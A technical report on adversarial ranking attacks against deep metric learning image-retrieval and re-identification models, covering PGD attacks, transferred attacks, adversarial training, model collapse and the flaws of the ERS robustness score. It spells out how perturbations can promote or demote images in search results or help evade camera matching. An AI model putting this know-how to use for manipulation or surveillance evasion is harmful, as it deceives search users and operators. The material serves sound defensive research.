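# Adversarial training for deep metric learning and its resistance to transferred ranking attacks

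## How embedding models rank images and how attacks change the ranking

Deep metric learning trains neural networks to measure how alike two images are. The network converts each image into a vector, called an embedding, and learns to place embeddings of the same thing close together and embeddings of different things far apart. Image search, face matching and person re-identification (finding one pedestrian in the footage of several cameras) all depend on such networks. As with other neural networks, a change to an image that a person would not notice can greatly alter the network's output, in this case by moving the embedding a long way. A seller can use such a change to raise a product in search results, and a suspect can use one to stay off a camera operator's list of matches. Most research on defenses has concentrated on adversarial training, in which the network learns from deliberately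 altered images.

### Ranking by distance

To rank a collection of candidate images against a query image, a retrieval system uses the network $f$ to compute the query's embedding, measures its distance to each candidate's embedding, and returns the candidates in order, nearest first. The distance is usually Euclidean, $d(x,y)=\|f(x)-f(y)\|$. Designers normally scale every embedding to length one, so the embeddings lie on a sphere (in 512 dimensions, for most of the models below) and all distances are between 0 and 2. The ranking depends only on these distances, so an attacker who can steer a single image's embedding controls where that image appears without changing the rest of the collection.

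*FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) describes a face-recognition system built at Google that represents each face as an embedding of only 128 numbers. The system judges that two photographs show the same person if the squared distance between their embeddings is below a threshold. To identify a person, it finds the labeled faces with the nearest embeddings.

A classifier needs a fixed list of possible answers, which these applications lack because shops add products and new people walk past cameras. *Transferable, Controllable, and Inconspicuous Adversarial Attacks on Person Re-identification With Deep Mis-Ranking* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) treats re-identification as a ranking problem because the number of identities is unlimited and the people in the test set never appear in the training set.

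The standard benchmarks reproduce that condition by testing the network on classes it did not see in training. *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning* (Roth, Milbich and colleagues, 2020) sets out the protocol that the main defense papers follow. CUB-200-2011, or CUB, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 classes of birds; the network trains on the first 100 classes and is tested on the other 100. CARS196 contains 16,185 images of 196 car models, with the classes split in half the same way. Stanford Online Products, or SOP, has 120,053 photographs of 22,634 products, each treated as a class. It has many more images than CUB but only about five per class, compared with roughly 59 in CUB.

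This report uses two measures of retrieval accuracy. Recall at 1 (R@1) is the share of queries whose top result belongs to the right class. Mean average precision (mAP) also takes into account results further down the list. Average precision for one query is based on the fraction of results that are correct up to and including each correct image, averaged over the correct images. If the only two correct images are at ranks 1 and 4, the fractions are 1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. mAP is the mean of these values over all queries. Roth and colleagues cut the list before computing mAP, either at the number of images in the query's class or at 1,000, so mAP values from different papers are not always comparable.

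Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking*, trained a ResNet-18 (a common 18-layer image network) on CUB with no defense and got an R@1 of 53.9 and an mAP of 26.1. The top result was right slightly more than half the time, and the rest of the list was much less accurate. With the larger ResNet-50 they got an R@1 of 53.3. Roth and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, a general collection of labeled photographs, with its last layer still random. Its R@1 was already 43.77. Metric learning on the bird images seems to add only about ten points, although the two set-ups differ in details such as embedding size. A defense can easily lower R@1 by more than ten points.

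### The triplet loss and the choice of triplets

The defenses in this literature nearly all start from the triplet loss. A triplet consists of an anchor image $a$, a positive $p$ from the same class and a negative $n$ from another class. The loss is

$$L = \max\big(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + \gamma\big),$$

where $\gamma$ is the margin, the amount by which the negative must be farther from the anchor than the positive is. Once a triplet meets that condition its loss is zero and it teaches the network nothing more. While the loss is above zero, its gradient pulls the positive's embedding straight toward the anchor and pushes the negative's straight away from it. Schroff and colleagues used squared distances with a margin of 0.2; the defense papers use plain distances and mostly keep the 0.2.

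Strip out the margin and what remains is the quantity that Zhou and Patel (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning*, call hardness:

$$H = d(a,p) - d(a,n).$$

On the unit sphere, hardness lies between −2 and 2. Suppose the positive is at distance 0.7 from the anchor and the negative at 0.8. Hardness is then 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1, and with a margin of 0.2 the loss is 0.1. The positive is already nearer, but the gap is smaller than the margin. If the negative were at 0.9, the loss would be zero. If it were at 0.5, hardness would be +0.2, the loss would be 0.4, and a search with this anchor would rank the negative above the positive.

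The number of possible triplets grows with the cube of the number of images, so no one trains on all of them. Many would be wasted effort anyway, because they already meet the margin. A rule called a triplet sampler picks triplets from each batch instead. In the defense experiments a batch holds 112 images with at least two from every class in it, so each anchor has a positive available. Zhou and Patel measured the mean hardness that five samplers produce, averaging over 1,000 batches of CUB images and using a ResNet-18 that had not yet trained on birds:

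| Sampler | What it picks | Mean hardness |
|---|---|---|
| Random | any positive and any negative | −0.164 |
| Semihard | a negative farther away than the positive, but by less than the margin | −0.126 |
| Softhard | a hard positive as well as a hard negative | −0.085 |
| Distance | negatives drawn with weights that depend on their distance | 0.043 |
| Hardest | the hardest negative in the batch | 0.044 |

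Even the Random average falls inside the margin, since a satisfied triplet needs a hardness of −0.2 or lower. Softhard triplets vary far more in hardness than the others. Their variance is 0.00122, about nine times that of Semihard triplets, so a Softhard batch mixes easy and difficult cases. Distance triplets are unexpectedly as hard as Hardest triplets. In 2021 Zhou and colleagues described the Distance sampler as more likely to choose very distant negatives, which should make its triplets easy. Hardness was measured before training, and the sampler may behave differently once the embeddings have spread out.

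Harder triplets provide more information per batch, but Schroff and colleagues found that always choosing the hardest negatives could make the network map every image to the same point early in training. They introduced semi-hard negatives to avoid this. An attacker's perturbation makes triplets even harder, so the sampler matters much more in adversarial training than in ordinary training.

### How an attack moves one query image

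An attack adds a perturbation $r$ to an image. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ limits how much any single pixel value can change, so that the result still looks like the original. In this literature the budget is usually 8/255, which means that each color value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may go up or down by at most 8, about 3 percent of the range. A 224 by 224 color image has 150,528 such values, and the attacker may change all of them at once.

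Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*, illustrate the stakes with product search. Imagine an advertising company that sits between shoppers and a search service and can retouch each query photograph on its way through. It wants candidate $c$ to appear near the top for query $q$. The rank itself is a whole number and gives no gradient to follow, so the attack needs a smooth stand-in. Zhou and colleagues reuse the form of the triplet loss, with the margin set to zero and a sum over all images $x$ in the collection:

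$$L(\tilde q) = \sum_{x} \max\big(0,\; d(\tilde q, c) - d(\tilde q, x)\big).$$

Each term is positive only while $x$ is ahead of $c$ in the ranking. When the sum reaches zero, no other image is nearer to the query than $c$.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, then searches for the perturbation. On one query image it runs as follows.

1. Set the altered query $\tilde q$ equal to the original $q$.
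2. Pass $\tilde q$ through the network and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, holding the network's weights fixed.
4. Change every pixel value by a small fixed step, usually 1/255, in the direction that lowers the loss. Only the sign of the gradient counts here, not its size.
5. Clip any value that has strayed more than 8/255 from the original, or that has left the valid range of brightness. This is the projection.
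6. Return to step 2 until the set number of steps is done.

Starting from the unmodified image, eight steps of 1/255 reach the edge of the budget, and two steps can use only a quarter of it. The evaluations below use 32 steps, which leaves plenty to adjust the perturbation along the boundary. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. An evaluator runs the attack once per test image, but a defender who uses PGD in training runs it at every update, so Zhou and Patel measure the computation of adversarial training as the number of PGD steps plus one.

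Attacks can move an image almost to the top of an undefended model's ranking. On SOP, Zhou and colleagues in 2021 picked candidates at random and perturbed each one to rank higher for one query. The average candidate rose from the middle of the ranking to the top 0.1 percent, or from around thirty-thousandth to around sixtieth place among 60,502 test images. The effect was smaller on small grayscale images. In the 2020 experiments by Zhou and colleagues on handwritten digits, a budget of 0.03, close to 8/255, moved the average candidate only from the 50th percentile to 33.4, and it took a budget ten times larger to reach 2.1. The later paper attributes the difference partly to how difficult the photographic datasets are to learn and partly to the size of the input. A digit has 784 pixel values that an attack can change, about one two-hundredth of what a color photograph has.

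### What the attacker has access to

Step 3 needs the network's gradients, and few attackers would have them. The literature divides attacks by how they get around this.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's parameters and runs PGD on the model directly, as in the recipe above.

In a transferred attack, the attacker runs PGD on another network, the surrogate, and submits the resulting image to the target unchanged. This works to the extent that separately trained networks react to the same perturbations. Zhou and colleagues claimed in 2020 that a perturbation computed on one ranking network can be used against another whose architecture and parameters are unknown. Wang and colleagues also test a harder condition for re-identification. Because images differ from one set of cameras to the next, they test attacks across datasets, where the attacker does not have the target's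 training data.

A query-based attack needs no surrogate. The attacker sends altered images to the running system and uses the results to adjust the next attempt. "Query" here means a request to the system, regardless of whether the perturbed image is the query or a candidate. A transferred attack doesn't use this trial and error, so the target's operator has no series of unusual requests to notice.

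A transferred attack is the natural choice for a seller who wants to rank higher in a shop's search results, because the shop's network is private and pretrained image networks are free to download.

### Adversarial training for classifiers

The standard defense comes from image classification. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) frames training as two nested problems, and ranking papers usually call the method the Madry defense after its first author. In symbols, the network's parameters $\theta$ should solve

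$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|r\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+r,\, y)\Big],$$

where $x$ is a training image and $y$ its label. The inner problem looks for the perturbation that hurts most within the budget, and PGD does this job. The outer problem adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the perturbed image. In practice each training step replaces the clean images in the batch with their attacked versions and then updates the network as usual.

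The worst perturbation changes whenever the parameters do, so it is not obvious that this procedure lowers the worst-case loss. The paper justifies the procedure with Danskin's theorem, which implies that, for continuously differentiable functions, the gradient taken at a solution of the inner problem gives a descent direction for the whole nested problem. Because PGD finds only approximate solutions, the theorem gives a reason to expect the procedure to work but doesn't prove that it will. In experiments that used the method to train classifiers, the worst-case loss did fall consistently.

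The direct way to extend adversarial training to metric learning is to replace the classification loss with the triplet loss and let the attacker perturb the anchor, the positive and the negative together. The attacker then maximizes the triplet loss by pushing hardness toward its maximum of 2. Training on triplets this hard tends to collapse. *Collapse-Aware Triplet Decoupling for Adversarially Robust Image Retrieval* describes this collapse as embedding all images so close together that retrieval stops working. The next section explains this failure.

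### The attacks used for testing

A ranking can be wrong in more ways than a class label can, and a defense that stops one kind of attack may not stop others. In 2021, Zhou and colleagues therefore assembled a set of nine attacks, each meant to represent a family of published attacks. The first four come from their own 2020 work.

- CA+ perturbs a candidate so that it rises in the results for a given query, as a seller might do with a photograph of his own product.
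- CA− perturbs a candidate so that it sinks, as he might do with a competitor's.
- QA+ perturbs the query so that a chosen candidate rises.
- QA− perturbs the query so that a chosen candidate sinks.
- ES, for embedding shift, moves the query's embedding as far as possible from where it started, in whatever direction works.
- LTM, for learning-to-misrank, pulls the farthest candidate of a wrong class toward the query and pushes the nearest candidate of the right class away.
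- TMA, the targeted mismatch attack, makes the query's embedding resemble that of a randomly chosen target image.
- GTM, or greedy top-1 misranking, pulls the query toward the nearest candidate of another class.
- GTT, or greedy top-1 translocation, tries to push the original top result out of the first four places.

Several of these attacks are simplified versions, and each simplification favors the attacker. The original learning-to-misrank attack by Wang and colleagues trained a separate network to generate its perturbations, while the version tested here keeps only the loss and optimizes each image with PGD. CA+ has to raise a candidate's rank for only one query. Raising it for several is harder because a candidate cannot be close to two queries that are far apart. Against one defended CUB model, CA+ brought candidates to the 15.5th percentile for a single query, but only to the 32.5th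 for ten queries at once.

The query attacks also omit a term, included in the full version of the attack, that keeps the original top results near the top. Without it, perturbing a photograph of a lamp to promote one product may fill the page with shelves and toasters, which a shopper would notice. On the same defended model, QA+ lifted candidates to percentile 15.1 without the term, but only to percentile 25.9 with it.

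### The Empirical Robustness Score

Zhou and colleagues combine the nine attacks in a single number from 0 to 100, the Empirical Robustness Score or ERS. Higher is better. Embedding shift counts twice, once for the distance moved (ES:D) and once for the R@1 that remains afterward (ES:R), so nine attacks give ten scores. Each raw result $z$ first goes onto a common scale:

- For CA+ and QA+, $z$ is the candidate's rank percentile after the attack. The candidates are random and start near 50, and a successful attack brings them to 0, so the score is $2z$.
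- For CA− and QA−, $z$ is again the percentile after the attack. Here the experimenters choose pairs from the top 1 percent, which start near 0, and a successful attack sends them to 100. The score is $100-z$.
- For TMA, $z$ is the cosine similarity between the perturbed query and its target, and the score is $100(1-z)$.
- For ES:D, $z$ is the embedding shift, at most 2, and the score is $100(1-z/2)$.
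- ES:R, LTM and GTM use the R@1 that survives the attack, as it stands.
- GTT uses the percentage of queries whose original top result stays in the top four.

ERS is the unweighted average of the ten scores. The table below shows the calculation for three ResNet-18 models on CUB, all attacked with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The undefended model and the anti-collapse model, which was trained with a defense described later, come from the 2021 paper. The collapsed model comes from a failed run that Zhou and Patel report. Each cell gives the raw result, then the score.

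| Score | Undefended | Anti-collapse | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA+ | 0.0 → 0.0 | 15.5 → 31.0 | 19.8 → 39.6 |
| CA− | 100.0 → 0.0 | 37.7 → 62.3 | 92.4 → 7.6 |
| QA+ | 0.0 → 0.0 | 15.1 → 30.2 | 42.0 → 84.0 |
| QA− | 99.9 → 0.1 | 32.2 → 67.8 | 51.9 → 48.1 |
| TMA | 0.883 → 11.7 | 0.472 → 52.8 | 1.000 → 0.0 |
| ES:D | 1.762 → 11.9 | 0.821 → 58.95 | 0.000 → 100.0 |
| ES:R | 0.0 | 11.1 | 1.2 |
| LTM | 0.0 | 9.4 | 1.2 |
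| GTM | 14.1 | 14.9 | 1.0 |
| GTT | 0.0 | 1.0 | 14.1 |
| ERS | 3.8 | 33.9 | 29.7 |
| Clean R@1 | 53.9 | 27.5 | 0.8 |

The anti-collapse model's ten scores are 31.0, 62.3, 30.2, 67.8, 52.8, 58.95, 11.1, 9.4, 14.9 and 1.0, and their average is 33.9.

On the sphere, a shift of 1.762 moves the undefended model's perturbed query about 124 degrees from its original position. The anti-collapse model limits the shift to 0.821, or about 48 degrees. With a margin of 0.2 between classes, the smaller shift is still enough to move an image past many of its neighbors.

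Percentiles, similarities and distances supply 303 of the 339 points in the anti-collapse model's total. The other 36 come from the four scores that record whether a good result is still at or near the top of the list. Under the greedy top-1 misranking attack, the defended model keeps the right answer on top for 14.9 percent of queries, compared with 14.1 percent for the undefended model. The rise in ERS from 3.8 to 33.9 mostly means that attacks displace images less far than they do in the undefended model.

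Clean accuracy also affects the score indirectly, because three of the ten ERS components are R@1 values under attack, which are unlikely to exceed the clean R@1. A model with a clean R@1 of 53.9 would have an ERS of at most about 86, even if no perturbation could affect it.

The collapsed model shows the worst defect of the ERS. It finds the right bird for only 0.8 percent of queries, yet it scores 29.7. Since every image has practically the same embedding, no perturbation can move one, and the model scores the full 100 points for embedding shift. Its ranking carries almost no information about the images, which leaves a query attack little to exploit, so it scores another 84 points under QA+. An ERS therefore means little without the clean R@1. Later work introduced a second score, ARS, which is discussed below together with the choice of which images to perturb.

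All ten scores come from white-box attacks. Zhou and colleagues deliberately left out transferred and query-based attacks, arguing that these are harder to carry out and that a model that resists white-box attacks will probably resist them too. Zhou and Patel treat white-box results as an upper bound on what an attacker without access can do, reasoning that adversarial training does not work by hiding gradients. The bound must hold for an ideal white-box attacker, who could always submit the transferred image if they found nothing better. PGD with 32 steps is strong but not ideal, so its results are not a guaranteed bound. A larger problem is that an upper bound does not show how far below it a shop's real risk lies, or whether the defense with the best white-box score is also the best against a perturbation computed on another model. The 2021 paper lists whether perturbations still transfer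 to strongly defended ranking models as a question for future work, and a separate section below covers the few measurements made since.

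## Why adversarial training makes metric-learning models collapse

A network that gives every image the same embedding cannot rank anything, but no perturbation can move its embeddings. Its triplet loss is low and fixed, and a strong attack during training can raise the loss of every useful network above that level.

### The cost of collapse

When all embeddings coincide, every distance is zero, so each triplet has a hardness of 0 and a loss equal to the margin, 0.2, with or without an attack. A network that separates the classes has a lower loss on clean images, but an attack can raise that loss to as much as 2.2, the value at the maximum hardness of 2.

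Subtracting the collapsed network's loss from a useful network's loss on the same triplet gives

$$\max(0,\,H+\gamma)-\gamma=\max(H,\,-\gamma).$$

With a margin of 0.2, a collapsed model has a loss of 0.2 on every triplet. The loss on an easy triplet is at most 0.2 lower than this, while the loss on a triplet that the attack has reversed can be up to 2 higher. Suppose an attack raises one triplet in five to a hardness of 1 and the other four still satisfy the margin. The losses are 1.2, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.24. Collapse would give a lower average loss, even though the network ordered four of the five triplets correctly under attack. With a larger margin, the loss on easy triplets can fall further below the loss under collapse, but if the average hardness is above zero, collapse gives the lower average loss at any margin.

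Random triplets in a network that has not yet trained on birds have an average hardness of −0.164, so an attack needs to add only 0.164 to bring the average to zero. Hardness is the difference between two distances, and the attacker can move both embeddings in each. If a perturbation can shift any embedding by $s$, hardness can therefore rise by as much as $4s$, and a shift of 0.041 per image could be enough if every shift were in the ideal direction. Attacks on the undefended CUB model shifted embeddings by 1.762 on average.

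A network whose classes were widely separated and whose embeddings hardly moved under attack would have a loss near zero, so collapse is not the best possible solution. But training starts where perturbations still move embeddings a long way, and from there collapse is probably the quicker way to lower the loss.

A classifier gains much less from constant features. If a classifier for 100 equally common bird species computes the same features for every image, the best it can do is give each species a probability of 1/100. Its cross-entropy loss is then ln 100, or about 4.6, which is the loss of pure guessing and roughly where an untrained classifier starts. The labels give the classifier a fixed reference, whereas the triplet loss compares embeddings only with one another, so they can all drift together. Some later defenses add a fixed reference to metric learning for this reason. Constant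 features would still lower a classifier's loss if an attack kept its average above 4.6, so the difference is one of degree.

### Collapse without an attacker

Schroff and colleagues saw collapse in ordinary training, caused by choosing the hardest negatives in large batches, typically of about 1,800 faces. *Mathematical Justification of Hard Negative Mining via Isometric Approximation Theorem* (Xu, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) cites contrasting work by Hermans and colleagues, in which training on batches of 72 images did not collapse and the hardest triplets gave the best results. Batch size may explain part of the conflict, since the nearest negative among 1,800 images will usually be closer than the nearest among 72.

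Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues (2020), in *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful*, traced the failure to the gradient of a loss that raises the anchor-positive cosine similarity and lowers the anchor-negative similarity. The gradient pushes the negative in the direction opposite to the anchor's vector. When the two vectors are nearly identical, this mostly shortens the negative's vector, and scaling it back to length one undoes the change. All embeddings also come from the same weights, so an update that moves the anchor toward the positive tends to carry a nearby negative along, an effect they call entanglement.

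Their formulas show how this can reverse an update. Suppose the anchor has a similarity of 0.6 to the positive and 0.95 to the negative, and the two lie in unrelated directions from it. A small step (a weighting factor of 0.1) raises the anchor-positive similarity by 0.118 but lowers the anchor-negative similarity by only 0.026. Entanglement then adds a fraction of each change to the other. The fraction is a constant times the product of the two similarities, or 0.57 if the constant is 1. The anchor-negative similarity therefore changes by −0.026 + 0.57 × 0.118 = +0.041, so the update moves the negative closer to the anchor.

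When Xuan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the hardest negatives and plotted the triplets over the first dozen updates, most moved as predicted, toward a similarity of 1 for both pairs. Training ended in this state on datasets where many triplets start out hard, including CUB and CARS196. They fixed this by only pushing the negative away, without pulling on the positive, whenever the negative was nearer. Training on the hardest negatives then worked, with an R@1 of 29.2 on Hotels-50K, a collection of hotel photographs, compared with 18.8 for semi-hard negatives. On CUB the gain was only one point. Hard negatives are evidently useful, and much of the problem comes from pulling on the positive at the same time.

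Zhou and Patel also trained on CUB with the hardest negative in each batch, but their network reached an R@1 of 48.9 without collapsing. Their batches were similar in size, with 112 images rather than 128, but their loss used plain distances. The gradient on the negative then has length one at any distance and points along the line between the two embeddings, so rescaling removes little of it. Its direction is less reliable when the negative is close. *Does Negative Sampling Matter?* (2024), a review of how training methods choose negatives, attributes high gradient variance to negatives that are too close to the anchor. The two experiments also differed in network and optimizer, so the loss may not fully explain why only one collapsed.

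Xu and colleagues prove that minimizing the triplet loss on the hardest negatives is equivalent, within a constant factor, to bringing the network close to a function that separates the classes. But they assume that the embeddings keep a minimum spread in every direction, which excludes collapse. They also set the margin to zero because they consider its effect negligible. The margin is decisive for collapse, however, because without it a collapsed network has zero loss and even meets their definition of separated classes.

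They also cite a proof by Levi and colleagues (2021) that a collapsed network is the best solution to the triplet loss when labels are random. In simplified form, the reasoning is that random labels put positives and negatives at the same average distance from the anchor, so average hardness is zero and no network can bring the average loss below the margin. An attack that raises average hardness to zero creates much the same situation.

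### The failure of direct min-max training

In 2020, Zhou and colleagues tried the Madry defense on ranking models, but the training loss diverged. They suggested that the adversarial examples might have been too strong. In 2021, Zhou and colleagues described the failure as model collapse caused by excessively hard examples, and Zhou and Patel observed the same. These descriptions do not quite match, since a collapsed network's loss settles at the margin rather than diverging. A loss that climbed and then settled at the margin of 0.2 would fit both. The three papers share a first author, so they do not independently confirm the result, but the arithmetic gives good reason to believe them.

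Zhou and Patel then tested how much hardness a model can handle during training. Their method raises a triplet's hardness only to a chosen target. A target of 2 amounts to direct min-max training, and a target equal to the triplet's own hardness amounts to ordinary training. Each run paired a source sampler, which picked the triplet to attack, with a target sampler, which picked an unperturbed triplet with the same anchor. The second triplet's hardness became the target. They trained a ResNet-18 on CUB for each of the 25 pairs. Training was ordinary when the two samplers were the same and adversarial, with eight PGD steps, when they differed. Each cell below gives clean R@1, then ERS.

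| Target ↓ / Source → | Random | Semihard | Softhard | Distance | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.9 / 3.8 | 43.9 / 5.4 | 48.3 / 13.7 | 52.7 / 4.8 | 51.0 / 4.7 |
| Semihard | 27.0 / 35.1 | 44.0 / 5.0 | 38.4 / 29.6 | 50.7 / 4.8 | 52.2 / 4.8 |
| Softhard | collapse | collapse | 55.7 / 6.2 | collapse | collapse |
| Distance | collapse | collapse | collapse | 51.4 / 4.9 | 52.6 / 5.1 |
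| Hardest | collapse | collapse | collapse | 54.7 / 5.4 | 48.9 / 5.0 |

Ten of the 20 adversarial runs collapsed, and the size of the average increase in hardness does not explain which ones. Going from Random to Semihard raises the average hardness measured before training by 0.038, and that run survived. The run that went from Semihard to Softhard collapsed, although its increase was almost the same, at 0.041.

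The target itself is a better predictor of collapse. All eight adversarial runs with Random or Semihard targets survived, and all four with Softhard targets collapsed. A Semihard target always lies between −0.2 and 0, so an attack that stops there leaves the triplet with a loss of at most 0.2, no higher than the loss of a collapsed model. Softhard targets have no such upper limit. Their average before training is below zero, but the sampler picks hard positives as well as hard negatives, and a few of its triplets are harder than those of the Hardest sampler. Those few were enough to collapse even the runs that started from Distance or Hardest triplets, where the source is harder than the target on average and the attack leaves many triplets unchanged. Zhou and Patel call this a slow collapse.

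Seven of the ten models that avoided collapse did not become robust. Their ERS is between 4.7 and 5.4, within the ordinary models' range of 3.8 to 6.2. They avoided collapse because they had hardly any adversarial training. If a source triplet is already harder than its target, the attack makes no change and the network trains on the clean images. This happens to a large share of triplets when the source sampler is the harder one. Pairing the Distance and Hardest samplers produces very weak perturbations because their triplets differ by only 0.001 in average hardness.

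The useful runs trained on a mix of attacked and clean triplets. Random source triplets with Semihard targets gave the highest ERS, 35.1, but cut R@1 from 53.9 to 27.0. Softhard source triplets with Semihard targets reached an ERS of 29.6 and kept R@1 at 38.4. Softhard triplets are harder than Semihard ones on average, but they vary so much that many are still easy enough to attack.

The Distance and Hardest samplers also show that a model doesn't always collapse when collapsing would lower its loss. Before training, their clean triplets have an average hardness of about +0.04, so the collapsed state would already have a lower loss. Ordinary training with these samplers still worked, because the network could also lower the loss by learning to recognize the birds.

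### Raising the target to zero

Zhou and Patel also tried targets that did not depend on a second triplet. The runs below all used Softhard source triplets and eight PGD steps. In one variant, the target follows the training loss. Its published settings imply a target between −0.018 and 0 once the loss drops below 0.2, which happens early. The similarity column gives the cosine similarity that the targeted mismatch attack (TMA) achieves between a perturbed query and a random target image.

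| Target hardness | Clean R@1 | mAP | Embedding shift | TMA similarity | ERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 37.8 | 22.1 | 0.850 | 0.541 | 31.2 |
| −0.1 | 36.8 | 21.7 | 0.633 | 0.668 | 33.8 |
| −0.018 to 0 | 34.8 | 15.2 | 0.244 | 0.934 | 36.1 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 29.7 |

Complete collapse occurs at a target of 0, as the arithmetic predicts. At that target, a successful attack gives every triplet a loss of at least 0.2, so a useful network can no longer have a lower loss than a collapsed one. With a target just below 0, the network still works, but its embeddings have begun to crowd together. ERS keeps rising almost until the network fails, so tuning the target by ERS alone would push the network toward collapse.

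The anti-collapse defense from 2021 seems to contradict this. Its attack pulls the positive and the negative together, and hardness is zero when they meet. Zhou and colleagues gave this as a reason to expect no collapse, and their models did not collapse. They probably avoided it because the attack usually fails to bring the two all the way together. The attack leaves the anchor unperturbed, and Zhou and Patel consider its goal harder to optimize in practice, so average hardness during training probably stays below zero.

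### How a constant embedding earns a good score

The run with a target of 0 is the collapsed model from the earlier ERS table. Its R@1 of 0.8 is no better than picking an image at random, which would be right about 1 percent of the time with 100 test classes of similar size. Yet its ERS of 29.7 is practically the same as the 29.6 of the working defense that pairs Softhard triplets with Semihard targets. Grouping the ten components shows where the points come from:

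| Components | Collapsed model | Working defense |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a chosen candidate's rank (CA+, CA−, QA+, QA−) | 179.3 | 148.3 |
| Similarity to a random target (TMA) | 0.0 | 32.0 |
| Embedding shift (ES:D) | 100.0 | 63.9 |
| Top results under attack (ES:R, LTM, GTM, GTT) | 17.5 | 51.5 |
| Total | 296.8 | 295.7 |
| ERS (total divided by 10) | 29.7 | 29.6 |

The collapsed model gets a third of its total from its full score for embedding shift, and most of the rest from the two attacks on the query. Candidates ended near the middle of the ranking, as they would in a shuffled list, whether the attacker tried to raise or lower them. The model gets 132 points for this because the ERS formula measures where a candidate ends up, not whether the ranking was meaningful before the attack.

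The attacks on candidates were more successful. CA− left candidates at percentile 92.4, although the average shift of a perturbed query rounds to zero. The embeddings must still differ by tiny amounts that determine the order. An exactly constant network would score even higher. If the system always broke ties in the same order, no attack could change any rank, and the network would get about 100 points each for CA+, QA+, QA−, the embedding shift and GTT. CA− would add only about 50, because its queries are images that rank in the top 1 percent when the candidate itself is the query. With a fixed order, these would be the same few images for every candidate, and the average candidate would start in the middle of their lists. The other four components would add nearly nothing. The ERS would be about 55, compared with 40.2 for the best defense that Zhou and Patel tested on CUB.

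### Partial collapse

Crowded embeddings are harder to notice than a complete collapse, because a ranking depends only on the order of the distances, however small they are. On CUB, moving the target from −0.1 to just below zero lowered R@1 by only two points but reduced mAP from 21.7 to 15.2. The nearest neighbor was usually still as good a match, but the rest of the list was much less accurate.

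Zhou and Patel look for partial collapse in the TMA results, where it appears as high similarity between unrelated images. The evidence is clearer when the embedding shift is also small, because images that the attack hardly moved must have been close already. High similarity alone can also result from a strong attack. The undefended CUB model reaches 0.883 because the attack can move a query most of the way to its target. In the run with the target just below zero, a similarity of 0.934 corresponds to a distance of about 0.36, and the attack shifts an embedding by about 0.24. Assuming PGD found the largest possible shifts, two randomly chosen bird images were therefore no more than about 0.6 apart on average before the attack, compared with 1.41 for unit vectors in unrelated directions.

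An extra loss term that Zhou and Patel add to organize images within a class has a similar effect. On CUB, as they raised its weight from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1.0, TMA similarity rose from 0.567 to 0.806 and 0.907, while the embedding shift fell from 0.783 to 0.487 and 0.329. ERS went up slightly each time. On SOP, raising the weight from 0.05 to 0.5 cut mAP from 25.7 to 10.2 but lowered ERS only from 61.2 to 60.1.

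Directly penalizing embedding shift also crowds the embeddings. Zhou and colleagues tried this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale clothing images, and reduced the shift to 0.022. TMA similarity was 0.964, so unrelated garments were at most about 0.29 apart before the attack. The model was still useful. Its R@1 was 71.2 on clean images, compared with 87.6 for the undefended network, and 51.4 under the embedding-shift attack, compared with 0.1. A model with crowded embeddings can therefore have real robustness, but a shift of 0.022 is less impressive when the distances between classes have also shrunk. A later metric, "collapseness", measures the crowding directly.

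## Training on images whose embeddings have been shifted as far as possible

In 2020, Zhou and colleagues introduced the first defense that trained ranking models successfully. Their training attack used PGD to move each image's embedding as far as possible from its original position, in any direction, instead of maximizing the triplet loss. This can make a triplet easier as well as harder, so training doesn't usually collapse. But the arbitrary directions cause other problems, and a small embedding shift turned out to be a poor indicator of robustness.

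### Why limiting movement should help

A seller might attack a ranking to promote his own product or to demote a competitor's. The two attacks move embeddings in different directions, but both have to move an embedding far. Zhou and colleagues argued that the Madry defense would have to handle each kind of attack separately, whereas a network whose embeddings barely move under attack should resist them all.

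Suppose a perturbation can shift an embedding by at most $s$. If the attacker perturbs the query, the triangle inequality implies that its distance to any candidate changes by at most $s$, so two candidates can swap places only if their original distances from the query differ by no more than $2s$. If the attacker perturbs a candidate, only that candidate's distance changes, so it can overtake only candidates that were ahead by $s$ or less. The protection therefore depends on the size of $s$ relative to the gaps between candidates' distances, and training that shrinks both by the same factor does not improve it.

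### One training step

The method is called Embedding-Shifted Triplet, or EST. For any image $x$, let

$$r^*(x)=\arg\max_{\|r\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} d(x+r,\,x)$$

be the perturbation within the budget that moves its embedding farthest. The EST loss is the ordinary triplet loss $L$ on three images altered in this way:

$$L_{\text{EST}}(a,p,n)=L\big(a+r^*(a),\;p+r^*(p),\;n+r^*(n)\big).$$

One training step runs as follows.

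1. The sampler picks a triplet from the batch.
2. PGD searches for $r^*$ for each of the three images separately, holding the weights fixed. The search uses neither the labels nor the other two images. The distance starts at zero, where it has no usable gradient, so the search needs a small offset to get going.
3. The altered images replace the clean ones, and the network computes the triplet loss on them.
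4. The optimizer updates the weights once.

This loss has no term that measures the shift, but Zhou and colleagues expected the shift to shrink once the network had learned to place altered images with their own classes.

The defense looked effective on handwritten digits. R@1 fell only from 99.1 to 98.3, and the embedding shift dropped almost to zero. With a budget of 0.3, CA+ raised the average candidate only to percentile 30.7, compared with 2.1 on the undefended network. The first layer's weights had moved closer to zero, which limits how much a small change in the pixels can alter that layer's output. The defense worked much less well on SOP, where R@1 fell from 63.1 to 46.4 and an attacked candidate still reached percentile 0.7 with a budget of 0.03.

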